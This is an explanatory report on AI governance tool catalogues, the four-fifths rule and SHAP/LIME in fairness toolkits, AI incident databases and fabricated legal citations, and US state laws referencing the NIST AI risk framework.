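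Visitors filter the catalogue using labels that ChatGPT drafts for these projects. The OECD's review may catch a wrong label, but a reviewer can correct one without running the tool.

Twice a year, the OECD invites organisations to update their catalogue entries. Removing entries that go two years without an update should clear out abandoned projects, but it could also remove a sound method that no longer needs changes.

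The OECD says it vets submissions, but it also says in a disclaimer that it doesn't vet the tools. In separate disclosures, it adds that it asks contributors to check their own entries and that it and its partners "do not independently verify" them. These statements are compatible if vetting means reading a description for sales talk and obvious mistakes. That is a reasonable job for a small staff, but someone who sees only the word "vets" would expect a more thorough check.

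The check for relevance also seems loose, even given the OECD's broad definition of a tool. In June 2026, the OECD added FlowMS, which looks for anomalies in water use in Amazon's buildings, and SegMate, which helps researchers apply computer vision to climate change. Neither description mentions checking an AI system. Another entry is for Amazon Nova Premier, an AI model that Amazon tested under its own safety framework.

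Companies can still present a listing as a mark of quality. When Holistic AI, which sells AI audits, announced that the OECD had accepted five of its products, it called them "approved tools" despite the OECD's disclaimer.

### What selection by popularity rewards

Popularity is some evidence of quality. A project with thousands of stars probably installs properly and has readable instructions and users who report bugs. But stars mostly come from programmers, who like tools that are quick to use. A bias test that gives a result from one line of code is likely to attract more stars than one that requires users to decide first which applicants to compare. People also have little reason to remove a star when a researcher finds a flaw in the method. A listing then brings the project more visitors, which adds to the increasing returns that Arthur described.

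*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins and Chen, 2024) gives popularity figures from February 2022 for four open-source fairness toolkits and records whether each toolkit suggested the rule's 80% threshold. The figures show that a toolkit's apparent popularity depends heavily on how popularity is measured.

| Toolkit | GitHub stars | Downloads | Suggests an 80% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
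| AI Fairness 360, from IBM | 1,635 | 178,736 | Yes |
| Fairlearn, from Microsoft | 1,190 | 391,898 | No |
| Aequitas, from the University of Chicago | 458 | 83,750 | Yes |
| Audit-AI, from the hiring company pymetrics | 273 | 21,159 | Yes |

AI Fairness 360 had the most stars, but Fairlearn had more than twice as many downloads. Watkins and Chen praise Fairlearn for suggesting no threshold and for warning users about the risks of reusing a measure in a different setting. A curator who admitted only projects with at least 1,500 stars would have listed AI Fairness 360 but not Fairlearn. Neither stars nor downloads measure how well a toolkit finds discrimination.

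The catalogue also lists metrics, the formulas for scoring a system, and the OECD says it finds new ones in the database of Papers with Code, a website launched in 2018 that linked machine learning papers to their code and results. The site went offline in mid-2025, according to *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026), and some of its benchmark tables and links are permanently lost. Codesota's *The Papers with Code API, and what replaced it* (2026) says that Meta shut the site down and that its API, which gave other software access to its data, stopped responding in July 2025. Codesota runs a competing service, but the two accounts agree on the timing.

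A Hugging Face employee has since started a revival of Papers with Code at a new address, which *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) describes as a way to follow the best results in each area of AI. In July 2026 the OECD still named Papers with Code as its source. Unless the OECD has switched to the revival or to a saved copy, its catalogue can't have gained metrics this way since the shutdown. The old metrics may be as good as before, but the OECD's account of how it keeps the catalogue current appears to be about a year out of date.

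### What the World Privacy Forum found

Kaye and Dixon did their survey of governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, and finished the research in October 2023. They looked at more than 30 tools and related documents, and reviewed in depth the 18 that met their definition of an AI governance tool. They searched these 18 for three methods that researchers had criticised: the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME. SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining why a model gave a particular output.

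Seven of the 18 tools mentioned, recommended or used at least one of the three methods. They came from Chile, India, Singapore (two), the US Government Accountability Office, the Inter-American Development Bank and the OECD, whose whole catalogue counted as one tool. Kaye and Dixon call such uses of the methods "off-label", the medical term for prescribing a drug outside its approved purpose.

The figure counts a passing mention the same as working software. The Government Accountability Office only named AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance that an agency might consider. One Singaporean document said firms could use LIME or SHAP but cautioned that such techniques may themselves introduce bias. By contrast, AI Verify, a testing package from another Singaporean agency, included SHAP in its software. AI Fairness 360 counted as a problem because one of its several algorithms for reducing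 bias draws on the 80% threshold, though many users may never run that algorithm. The survey is therefore better evidence of how far the three methods had spread than of how much harm they had done.

Kaye and Dixon report at least 12 OECD catalogue entries with off-label measures in their main findings, but name 15 in their appendix. Three of the 15 are toolkits that use the 80% threshold: Aequitas, AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing. The other 12 involve SHAP, LIME or related techniques, so the lower figure probably leaves out the toolkits. SHAP and LIME each appear twice under slightly different names, which suggests that nobody checked closely for duplicates. The list also includes Data Shapley, which estimates how much each training example contributes to a model. It doesn't explain the model's decisions, so Kaye and Dixon's criticisms don't directly apply to it.

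Karine Perset, who led the OECD's work on AI governance, agreed with the criticism but said that the OECD couldn't vet every tool and didn't endorse any (Andrews, *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools*). The OECD was working on a way for people to report problems with a tool. Dixon had helped to create the catalogue, so the complaint came from someone who wanted it to succeed. Kaye told Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, that influential organisations need to evaluate tools better before publishing them.

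The catalogue has since added formal AI standards from the AI Standards Hub, as Khullar describes. These have gone through standards bodies, but adding them doesn't affect the older entries. In August 2026 the catalogue's listing showed a tool's type, country of origin and upload date, with the same disclaimer underneath. It didn't flag known problems or show whether anyone had validated a tool. A warning could still appear on a tool's own page, but someone comparing tools in the list wouldn't see it.

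### How much evidence the tools have

A curator who required evidence of validation would have far fewer tools to list. In *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025) searched the research literature and found 1,313 papers, which they narrowed down to 226 tools. Only 82 of these (36.3%) came with any sign of validation. The paper gives the number without validation as 151, but 226 minus 82 is 144, which also matches the paper's percentage.

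Even the 82 had to meet only a lenient standard. A hypothetical case study counted as validation, as did a test of the code or a pilot in a real organisation. But Kuehnert and colleagues looked for validation done before publication, so they would have missed later tests by other people. Two of them labelled some of the tools independently. They report high agreement on who each tool was for and which stage of development it addressed, but give no figure for agreement on validation. Their sample came from academic papers, so the share of validated tools could be higher or lower in the OECD catalogue.

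The list of validated tools includes Aequitas and AI Fairness 360, although Kaye and Dixon object to both. The two judgements can both be right, because software can calculate a ratio correctly and be pleasant to use even if the ratio is the wrong thing to measure.

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 tools. Most tested whether people could use the tool, usually by watching or interviewing a small group in a laboratory. Few tested whether it was effective, meaning that using it caused the change its designers wanted. Testing the effectiveness of a form for documenting datasets, for example, would mean finding out whether companies that use it misuse data less often, which takes longer than checking whether engineers can fill it in and requires the companies' cooperation.

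If the OECD admitted only tools with proof of effectiveness, the catalogue would be nearly empty. Berman and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, also warn that a narrow focus on evaluation could discourage new tools. They point to a less drastic approach in American education, the What Works Clearinghouse, which the Department of Education's research institute set up to assess the studies behind teaching methods. The OECD could similarly keep a tool in its catalogue and state what evidence supports it, but Perset's reply suggests that the OECD doesn't have the staff to read the studies.

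### How the four-fifths rule got into fairness software

The earliest mention of the four-fifths rule that Watkins and Chen found is in guidance California issued in 1972. By one account, the people who drafted it wanted a proper statistical test but knew that the state's enforcement staff couldn't run one. Some favoured a threshold of 70% and others 90%, so they settled on 80%. Watkins and Chen found no official justification for the number.

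Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection. They would generally regard a failure to meet it as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a hiring practice put a group at a disadvantage even if nobody intended it. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference could sometimes count as adverse impact, and a larger one sometimes might not. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, faced up to 80,000 investigations a year and needed a way to choose among them. Official answers to questions about the guidelines said that the rule was "not intended as a legal definition".

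To prove discrimination in court, plaintiffs have to compare the right populations, show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and link it to a particular practice. The employer can then argue that the business needs the practice. According to Watkins and Chen, courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance than to the four-fifths rule. In 2021 a federal court decided that an employer couldn't defeat a claim just by satisfying the rule.

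Computer scientists took up the threshold in 2015, when Michael Feldman and colleagues published a formula for disparate impact, the legal term for this kind of discrimination. Under their formula, there is disparate impact if the minority group's selection rate divided by the majority group's is 0.8 or less. They wrote that they had chosen 0.8 for "notational convenience only".

Unlike the 1978 rule, the formula covers any yes-or-no decision, including decisions about loans or school places. It also always compares the minority with the majority, while the 1978 rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 60% of applicants from a minority and 40% of those from the majority. The 1978 rule gives a ratio of 40/60, or 0.67, which the agencies would flag, while the formula gives 60/40, or 1.5, which would not be flagged.

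Toolkits then applied the four-fifths threshold further outside hiring. Aequitas treated any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, and used this range for other measures too, such as how often a system wrongly flags people in each group. IBM used the threshold in an AI Fairness 360 tutorial on medical spending. The instructions for Audit-AI incorrectly called 80% "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". FairPlay, a company that monitors mortgage lending, also used the threshold, although the US fair lending regulations don't mention the four-fifths rule.

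Watkins and Chen count at least 600,000 downloads of the toolkits they surveyed and worry about the scale of misuse. But more than half of those downloads were of Fairlearn, a toolkit with no suggested threshold. The other three open-source toolkits had about 284,000 between them, and one user can account for many downloads.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, has a methodology for assessing fairness in finance called FEAT, after its four principles (fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency). Kaye and Dixon found that it refers to the four-fifths rule and describes AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas as commonly used tools. Kaye told Andrews that they didn't know enough to say how much the reference affects assessments. The pilot document for AI Verify also lists AI Fairness 360 as part of its package, and Kaye told Hendrix that this brought in an IBM algorithm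 built around the four-fifths rule. The OECD catalogue lists the toolkits too, which makes the threshold available to users in every country.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. Auditors must divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's, as in the four-fifths rule, but the city's rules set no minimum ratio. An employer could therefore publish a ratio of 0.6 and still comply with this law, though it might face a discrimination claim under another. Readers who know the four-fifths rule will probably apply its 80% threshold themselves. Holistic AI sells audits for this law and announced that they were among its products accepted into the OECD catalogue.

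### Where the ratio misleads

The four-fifths rule uses only the ratio between two selection rates, so it doesn't account for the absolute difference between them or the number of people involved. Three invented cases show the errors this can cause.

| Selected from group A | Selected from group B | Ratio | Result | Gap | How often chance alone gives a gap this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 30 of 1,000 (3%) | 0.75 | Fails | 1 point | About 1 time in 4 |
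| 900 of 1,000 (90%) | 730 of 1,000 (73%) | 0.81 | Passes | 17 points | Almost never |
| 5 of 10 (50%) | 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.60 | Fails | 20 points | About 2 times in 3 |

In the first case the employer fails over a difference of ten people in a thousand, which could easily be luck. In the second it passes, although 170 fewer people from group B got through and chance can't plausibly explain the gap. If the employer compared rejection rates instead, it would find that people in group B were 2.7 times as likely to be rejected (27% against 10%).

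The third case involves so few people that the rule is nearly useless. Suppose an employer fills eight places by drawing from a hat that holds ten names from each group. The rule is satisfied only if each group gets exactly four places, because even a split of five and three gives a ratio of 0.6. A fair lottery would therefore fail about 65% of the time.

The result also depends on which groups are compared. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants each from white men, white women, Black men and Black women, and selects 40% of each of the first three groups but 25% of Black women. The selection rate is 32.5% for women and 40% for men, a ratio of 0.81. The ratio for Black and white applicants is the same. The employer therefore passes the four-fifths rule on both sex and race, although it selects Black women at only 0.63 times the rate of everyone else. Kaye and Dixon discuss this problem as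 "fairness gerrymandering". Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to report results for combinations of groups because of this problem.

The rule becomes even less informative when developers build a system to satisfy it. Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, warn that developers who use such tests as design targets can game them. A company could pass by inviting a few more women to interview at random, without getting any better at recognising good candidates of either sex. Several toolkits offer a "disparate impact remover", which alters the data to improve the ratio. In a legal dispute, by contrast, the employer would have to find out what caused the gap and whether a less discriminatory method would serve the same purpose.

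### The case for a cheap first screen

The four-fifths rule looks much better when used as its drafters intended, as a quick way for an agency to sort tens of thousands of cases. Anyone can work it out from a few counts, without a statistician or software. The agency can tolerate errors that a court couldn't, because a false alarm takes some of an investigator's time, and a case that the rule misses may still reach the agency through a complaint.

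Significance tests can also flag trivial differences, a weakness the ratio helps to correct. If an employer selects 50% of 100,000 applicants from one group and 49.5% of 100,000 from another, the difference is statistically significant, but the ratio is 0.99 and few people would call the gap serious. It therefore makes sense to use both tests. The Californian drafters expected investigators to apply the 80% test first and to run a significance test only if the employer failed. That sequence would clear the employer who chose five people from one group and three from the other, but it would still miss the 17-point gap because that employer passes the first test.

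The argument that statistical testing costs too much has weakened since 1972, when it needed scarce specialists. A toolkit that calculates the ratio could instantly run a significance test on the same numbers. For the agency, a pass meant that other cases came first, but when a toolkit reports a pass as "fair", the inquiry may end there. Watkins and Chen fear that companies will treat the result as a certificate of compliance. They concede that they have no data on how the toolkits have affected anyone and can't show that the 2015 formula led toolkit makers to adopt the threshold.

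This is a partial case of lock-in. A better way to judge whether a gap is due to chance has long been available and practical. There is less evidence that people keep the threshold because others do. Watkins and Chen found one data scientist who couldn't find a suggested threshold in Fairlearn, looked in AI Fairness 360 and used its 80% threshold. But Fairlearn became the most downloaded of the four toolkits even though it had no threshold, so toolkit makers were evidently free to leave it out.

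Many users may not know about the problem. Kaye and Dixon suspect that the rule's limits are less widely understood than those of SHAP, especially where programmers have buried the threshold in code. Those users need a warning next to the result, which is much easier than getting a whole industry to switch at once. The rule's original purpose has weakened since a presidential order in April 2025 told US federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, but toolkits can keep applying the 80% threshold regardless.

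### SHAP and LIME

SHAP divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. It uses the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to measure how much each player contributes to a team's result. Suppose a lender's model gives the average applicant a score of 50. Considering only one applicant's income would raise the score to 70, and considering only her debts would lower it to 40. Considering both gives her a score of 65.

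Income adds 20 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, after debts, so its Shapley value is the average, 22.5. Debts take away 10 points if they come first and 5 if they come second, so their value is −7.5. The two values add up to the 15 points between the average score and hers. With dozens of inputs there are too many orders to try them all, so the software usually uses shortcuts.

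LIME, a method from 2016, explains a model's decision by making many slightly altered copies of the case, such as the same applicant with a little more income or a little less debt. It records the model's output for each copy and fits a simple formula to the results. The weights in that formula are the explanation. Because LIME generates the copies at random, a second run can give a different explanation of the same decision. Programmers can make it repeat the same random choices, but the explanation would still depend on an arbitrary draw.

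Both methods work with any kind of model, and this helped to make them popular. Kaye and Dixon cite a 2020 study of 30 organisations in which measures of how much each input mattered were the most common kind of explanation, and Shapley values the most common of those measures. They also describe several ways in which people go wrong with them:

- A user may take the explanation of one decision as a description of the whole model.
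- A simple formula can misrepresent a complicated model, particularly a neural network.
- The person running SHAP has to decide which inputs count as separate "players", and a different choice can change the answer.
- A company can manipulate the explanation, for example to hide how much weight its model gives to a sensitive characteristic.

In a survey of data scientists who used SHAP-based tools, many couldn't say accurately what the scores meant, and some trusted the tools because they were popular. A catalogue that admits tools based on how many stars they have could reinforce that trust.

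SHAP and LIME still have legitimate uses. If a developer sees that a medical model relies heavily on the hospital's name, that is worth investigating even if the exact score is unreliable. The lender's applicant needs to be more careful in interpreting her results. A value of 22.5 for income describes how the model arrived at her score, but she can't use it to work out how much more she would have to earn to get the loan, or to conclude that the model is fair.

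The studies that Kaye and Dixon reviewed go up to 2023, so they don't show how well newer versions work. In 2025, Kuehnert and colleagues still cited SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule as examples of concrete guidance, while noting concerns that such tools are too narrow to achieve the principles behind them. Their review left out tools that consist of a single explanation method, so its validation figures don't cover SHAP or LIME. For decisions with serious consequences, some researchers whom Kaye and Dixon cite recommend avoiding the problem by using a model simple enough for people to follow directly. A lender that did this could show applicants the actual calculation.

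## Whether recording incidents prevents their repetition

A flawed fairness test can stay in a catalogue for years, partly because the curator rarely hears about the people the test misjudged. People who run incident databases collect that kind of information, hoping that those who know about a failure will avoid repeating it.

The hope comes from aviation. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, when companies were repeating one another's mistakes and nobody kept a shared record of them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits much of aviation's safety to the systematic study of past accidents. But aviation has several things besides a record that AI databases mostly lack:

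- Confidential first-hand reports. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, notes that aviation reports can cover everything from loading to disembarkation, and that people can file them without being identifiable. In the United States, pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them.
- Investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board examines wreckage, flight recordings and maintenance records. The editors of an AI database mostly read the news.
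- An authority that can order changes. The Federal Aviation Administration can make every US operator of an aircraft type inspect or replace a faulty part. Nobody has to read an entry in the AI Incident Database, let alone act on it.

Engines, training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades, so aviation's record doesn't show how much a database would achieve by itself.

### How a news report becomes an entry

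Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital's chatbot recommended the wrong dose of a drug and a patient fell ill. Anyone can submit the article to the AI Incident Database. An editor then checks whether it describes an incident, which Paeth and colleagues define as an alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. The editor can do this because the harm only has to be alleged, so nobody has to prove that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot.

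If an article says only that a researcher got a chatbot to recommend a dangerous dose, an editor files it as an "issue", a harm that hasn't yet happened or that nobody has detected. The OECD calls this a "hazard", and the database plans to align its term with the OECD's. If two articles report harm to the same patient, they share one incident number. If the same chatbot gives another patient the same bad advice for the same reason, the editor can treat the case as a "variant" of the first incident.

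The last step is to classify the incident. One taxonomy, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, which someone can observe, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. Clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement among the people applying it, but some disagreement remained. Another taxonomy covers a system's goals, its methods and the technical causes of its failure. It marks each cause as known or potential, which is sensible when the evidence is a newspaper article. It is of little use for classifying a deepfake (a fabricated video, image or recording), because the software may have done exactly what its user wanted.

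Some events don't fit the scheme well. One entry covers an official investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, while another covers a single deepfake of Olena Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady. Russian disinformation campaigns change form over time, so editors sometimes record a whole campaign as one incident. In another case, YouTube allegedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. Any harm was to public debate, and it's unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed. Anyone who counts entries is therefore adding up very different amounts of harm.

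Other collections also rely on public reports but have very different totals. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) combined three of these collections.

| Repository | What it collects | Entries used |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harms and near harms, which editors group into incidents | 1,200 |
| AIAAIC repository | Incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, with particular attention to transparency and accountability | 1,478 |
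| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | Incidents and hazards in the world's news media, updated almost continuously | 7,027 |

The OECD's monitor has nearly six times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. Both cover the whole world, so the difference must come from how they search and what they count. The OECD has also written a common reporting framework that sets out what an incident report should contain. According to McGregor, the framework built on the AI Incident Database's work and prompted European and international standards bodies to start work on incident standards. A tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reclassifies the AI Incident Database's entries by type of risk and severity.

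### What press reports leave out

Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, warn that the AI Incident Database favours events that attracted media or academic attention. A fake video of a politician makes the news the day it appears, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a screening tool may never learn that software was involved, so no reporter hears about it. A company that searches the database and finds nothing like its own product therefore can't conclude that the product is safe. Faults that engineers catch before release are also nearly absent. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classes only 2% of incidents as occurring before deployment.

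The same tracker attributes 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those reported in 2025, to malicious actors. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation account for 329 of the 426 incidents in that category. A policymaker who set priorities from these figures would focus more on scams and less on unfair hiring software. That could be the right choice, but the figures would look much the same if only journalists' interest in deepfakes had grown.

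Press coverage also distorts the record of remedies. Popchanovska and colleagues point out that retraining a model or changing how staff monitor it usually happens in private, whereas lawsuits, fines and public statements reach the news. A company that used these records to decide how to respond to an accident would learn more about lawsuits than about how to fix the system.

A count of incidents also doesn't show how often they happen relative to use. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, asks whether AI is getting safer on a "miles traveled" basis. Suppose self-driving cars have 20 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 40 crashes in 40 million miles the next. The number of crashes doubles, but crashes per million miles fall from 2 to 1. Someone knows the mileage for cars, but for most other AI systems there is no public record of how often people use them for a given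 task. A rising count could therefore mean worse systems, more use or more attentive reporters.

### Fabricated citations in court

Court filings that cite invented cases are a good test of whether publicity prevents repetition, because the error is easy to confirm, judges write about it publicly, and the first famous example was widely publicized.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline, the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the court and the airline questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm. He also made them write to their client and to each judge whose name was on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the judge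 was punishing both the original mistake and their refusal to correct the record.

Castel's opinion warned about fake cases but briefly helped spread one. He attached the fake case to the opinion, and Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, both imported the case's full text with working links, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within days and now put a notice on opinions that discuss invented cases. By June 2026 only one other court had cited that fake case, as an example of the danger. The two companies that controlled the databases could correct them directly, which nobody can do for lawyers' research habits.

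The episode also entered general incident collections, including the OECD's monitor, and guidance for lawyers followed. In Formal Opinion 512 of 2024, quoted by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, the American Bar Association told law firm managers to set clear policies on generative AI. It added that how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. In May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court amended its rules to require verification in filings that the cited authorities exist. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI but decided against it.

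Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, had assumed in 2023 that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. By May 2025, a database started a month earlier by Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, listed 116 cases of AI hallucinations in legal filings. They came from 12 countries, and 20 were from May. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports that the count reached 712 by the end of the year, with about 90% of the decisions dating from 2025. By November 23, 2026, it stood at 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). That month the European Court of Human Rights barred a lawyer whose AI-drafted submissions cited nonexistent cases and invented paragraphs of real ones, according to The Irish Times' *Lawyer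 barred from European court over ‘numerous’ errors in submissions* (2026).

Charlotin's total includes any decision in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material an AI system had made up, whether or not a lawyer was punished. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was only alleged. About 60% of the American entries involve people representing themselves, who have little reason to read bar guidance. In October 2026, Vaquill found 587 American entries involving a lawyer, of which 116 recorded a professional sanction. Entries involving a lawyer still rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and there were 361 for 2026 by October 10.

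### Whether the later cases show failure

Publicity didn't stop people from filing invented cases, but it may have reduced how many did. Far more people were using chatbots in 2026 than in 2023, and nobody knows how many would have filed invented cases without the warnings. Charlotin, who started the database to find out whether there was a real problem, told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

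Clio, which sells software to law firms, gives a rough rate in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* of one documented example of AI hallucination for every 41,000 US cases, based on about 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023. The rate is hard to interpret because the 40 million include cases in which nobody used AI, and the documented examples leave out invented citations that nobody noticed. UNC Law Library says of the whole record that "we are only seeing the instances when someone got caught".

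Researchers can measure invented citations better in scientific papers, because they can check the references themselves rather than wait for someone to complain. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 invented citations appeared in 2025 alone. Preprint sites and journals had caught only a fraction of them. A similar audit of court filings would show the trend more clearly than another thousand database entries.

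The number of new court cases has begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by late November. At that pace, the fourth-quarter total would be a little over 200. Some of the drop may disappear as older decisions come to light, but it looks too large for that delay to fully explain.

Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If he's right, the fix protects even people who never read about earlier incidents, just as replacing a faulty aircraft part protects pilots who never read the accident report. A judge who fines a lawyer can't, in the same case, order the chatbot's developer to fix it. Embarrassing headlines may have led developers to work harder on the problem, but there's no direct evidence that the databases influenced them.

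The errors may also be getting harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites the Fifth Circuit's February 2026 observation that they are now often false quotations or misstatements of law. A judge's clerk can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist, but has to read a real case to find that it doesn't support the lawyer's claim. Charlotin's database includes such errors only if a court notices them.

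People can also draw the wrong rule from the best-known incident. After *Mata*, a law firm might reasonably have banned ChatGPT and bought a product designed for lawyers. But UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up real sources still produced false material 17% to 33% of the time. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 117 name a tool. About 57 of these involve ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 involve products sold to lawyers. The better rule is the duty lawyers already had before chatbots existed, which is to check every citation against the original, whatever tool produced it.

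### Evidence that databases change practice

There is no controlled evidence that AI incident databases prevent repeat incidents. Nobody appears to have tested this by showing relevant past incidents to randomly chosen product teams and comparing what they built with the work of other teams.

Popchanovska and colleagues conducted the largest study of what happens after incidents. They used a language model to extract responses from 9,705 news articles, one for each entry, and found at least one response in 6,902. Companies switched off features, paid compensation or denied responsibility, while courts and regulators issued orders and fines. In an independent check, also by a language model, about 87% of 375 extracted statements were judged faithful to the article.

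Popchanovska and colleagues state that their data don't show whether anyone carried out the announced responses, or whether the responses prevented recurrence. The data are also limited as evidence of what databases achieve, because for the AI Incident Database the study used the first report linked to each incident. Most of the responses in those reports had probably happened before anyone created the database entry, so something else must have prompted them, perhaps pressure from reporters, regulators or angry customers.

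Journalists have used the database to report on deepfake fraud, and thousands of researchers, teachers and engineers have drawn on its work. But McGregor had expected companies and governments to collect and share incidents, and said in June 2026 that this "has not materialized in the way we hoped". The main obstacle for companies is liability. A frank account of how a product hurt someone would help engineers elsewhere, but the injured person's lawyer may be able to demand it in court and use it against the company. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

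McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could well make a company's own products safer, but it wouldn't help a competitor about to make the same mistake, which was the purpose of the shared database.

Kornilova and colleagues describe a more practical attempt to show people relevant incidents while they can still act. Searching by product name works badly, because one model may have hundreds of unrelated uses and two different models may fail in the same job. Trustible, a company that sponsors the database, therefore uses software to write a short statement of what the system in each incident was for. It does the same for a customer's planned system and looks for incidents with similar statements. A customer building a coding assistant might then see that a rival's assistant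 had reproduced unlicensed code. The paper gives no example of a customer changing a design because of a match. Experience with checklists in medicine is a reason for caution, since researchers who had the right checklist still left out half of the items on it.

Governments are at an earlier stage. At a NIST workshop on May 14, 2026, Raunak and Cihon proposed separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction, and planned recommendations for each (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). Turri proposed a compulsory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. These proposals would supply much of what aviation has, but the workshop gathered ideas and produced no evidence on whether they would work for AI.

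McGregor proposes that governments begin with security incidents, because companies are already used to sharing information about software flaws. That is probably the easiest way to start, but many of the harms already in the database, such as biased hiring models and invented citations, aren't security incidents and would have to be covered later.

### Reports that the law requires

Some governments now require developers to report incidents. California's SB 53 gives developers of frontier models 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident. Starting January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to report within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents to authorities. Developers have access to logs and staff that journalists don't, so these reports should be much better evidence about causes than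 press articles, provided the developers investigate properly.

The reporting duties in California and the EU will cover few incidents. McGregor notes that they apply only to the most serious or safety-critical cases, and that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute incident data at scale doesn't yet exist. California's definition, for example, includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but not a chatbot that invents a court case. H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, would define the kinds of incident and create a path to federal reporting, starting with voluntary steps.

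Most of what developers report won't become public in detail. California exempts individual reports from its public records law and requires its emergency office to publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. New York's reports also go to the state rather than to a public database. Confidentiality may make developers more forthcoming, as it does pilots. But American investigators also publish detailed findings on individual plane crashes, so an airline can learn which part failed and check its own fleet. An annual summary that leaves out the developer, the model and the failed safeguard would leave other AI companies with very little to check in their own systems.

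## How law turns a voluntary framework into a requirement: the NIST AI RMF

Incident reporting laws apply after something has gone wrong, but several US states have also tried to influence what companies do beforehand, often by referring to outside standards such as the NIST AI RMF. NIST can't make anyone follow its framework, but a legislature can require companies to take it into account, require them to explain publicly how they use such standards, or give legal protection to those that follow it. Short summaries can make these laws sound stronger than they are, so the wording of the statutes matters.

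### A duty to have a risk programme

Colorado passed the first US law to require a risk programme based on recognised AI frameworks, according to Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?*, an overview for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. The act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) required deployers, the companies that use an AI system in their business, to run a programme for finding and reducing the risk that a high-risk system would discriminate. The programme had to be "reasonable considering" the latest version of the NIST AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard), or another recognised framework about as strict as the act. It also had to be reasonable considering the deployer's size, what its systems did, and how much sensitive data they used.

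The text is looser than Fryc's description of it as mandating adherence to the frameworks. A company that skipped some of NIST's 72 subcategories could still have argued that its programme was reasonable for a business of its size. A deployer that complied with its duties under the act gained a presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the attorney general would have had to rebut.

The strongest argument for repositories is that they help small companies with no safety staff. Colorado's duty to have a risk programme would not have applied to many of these companies, because it exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

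The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) contains a weaker duty. After putting an AI system that controls critical infrastructure into use, the deployer must write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the latest NIST AI RMF or another recognised framework. The duty applies only to systems that help to make a "consequential decision", a term the act doesn't define. The act sets no deadline for writing the policy and no penalty for failing to write it, and it doesn't require the deployer to show the policy to anyone.

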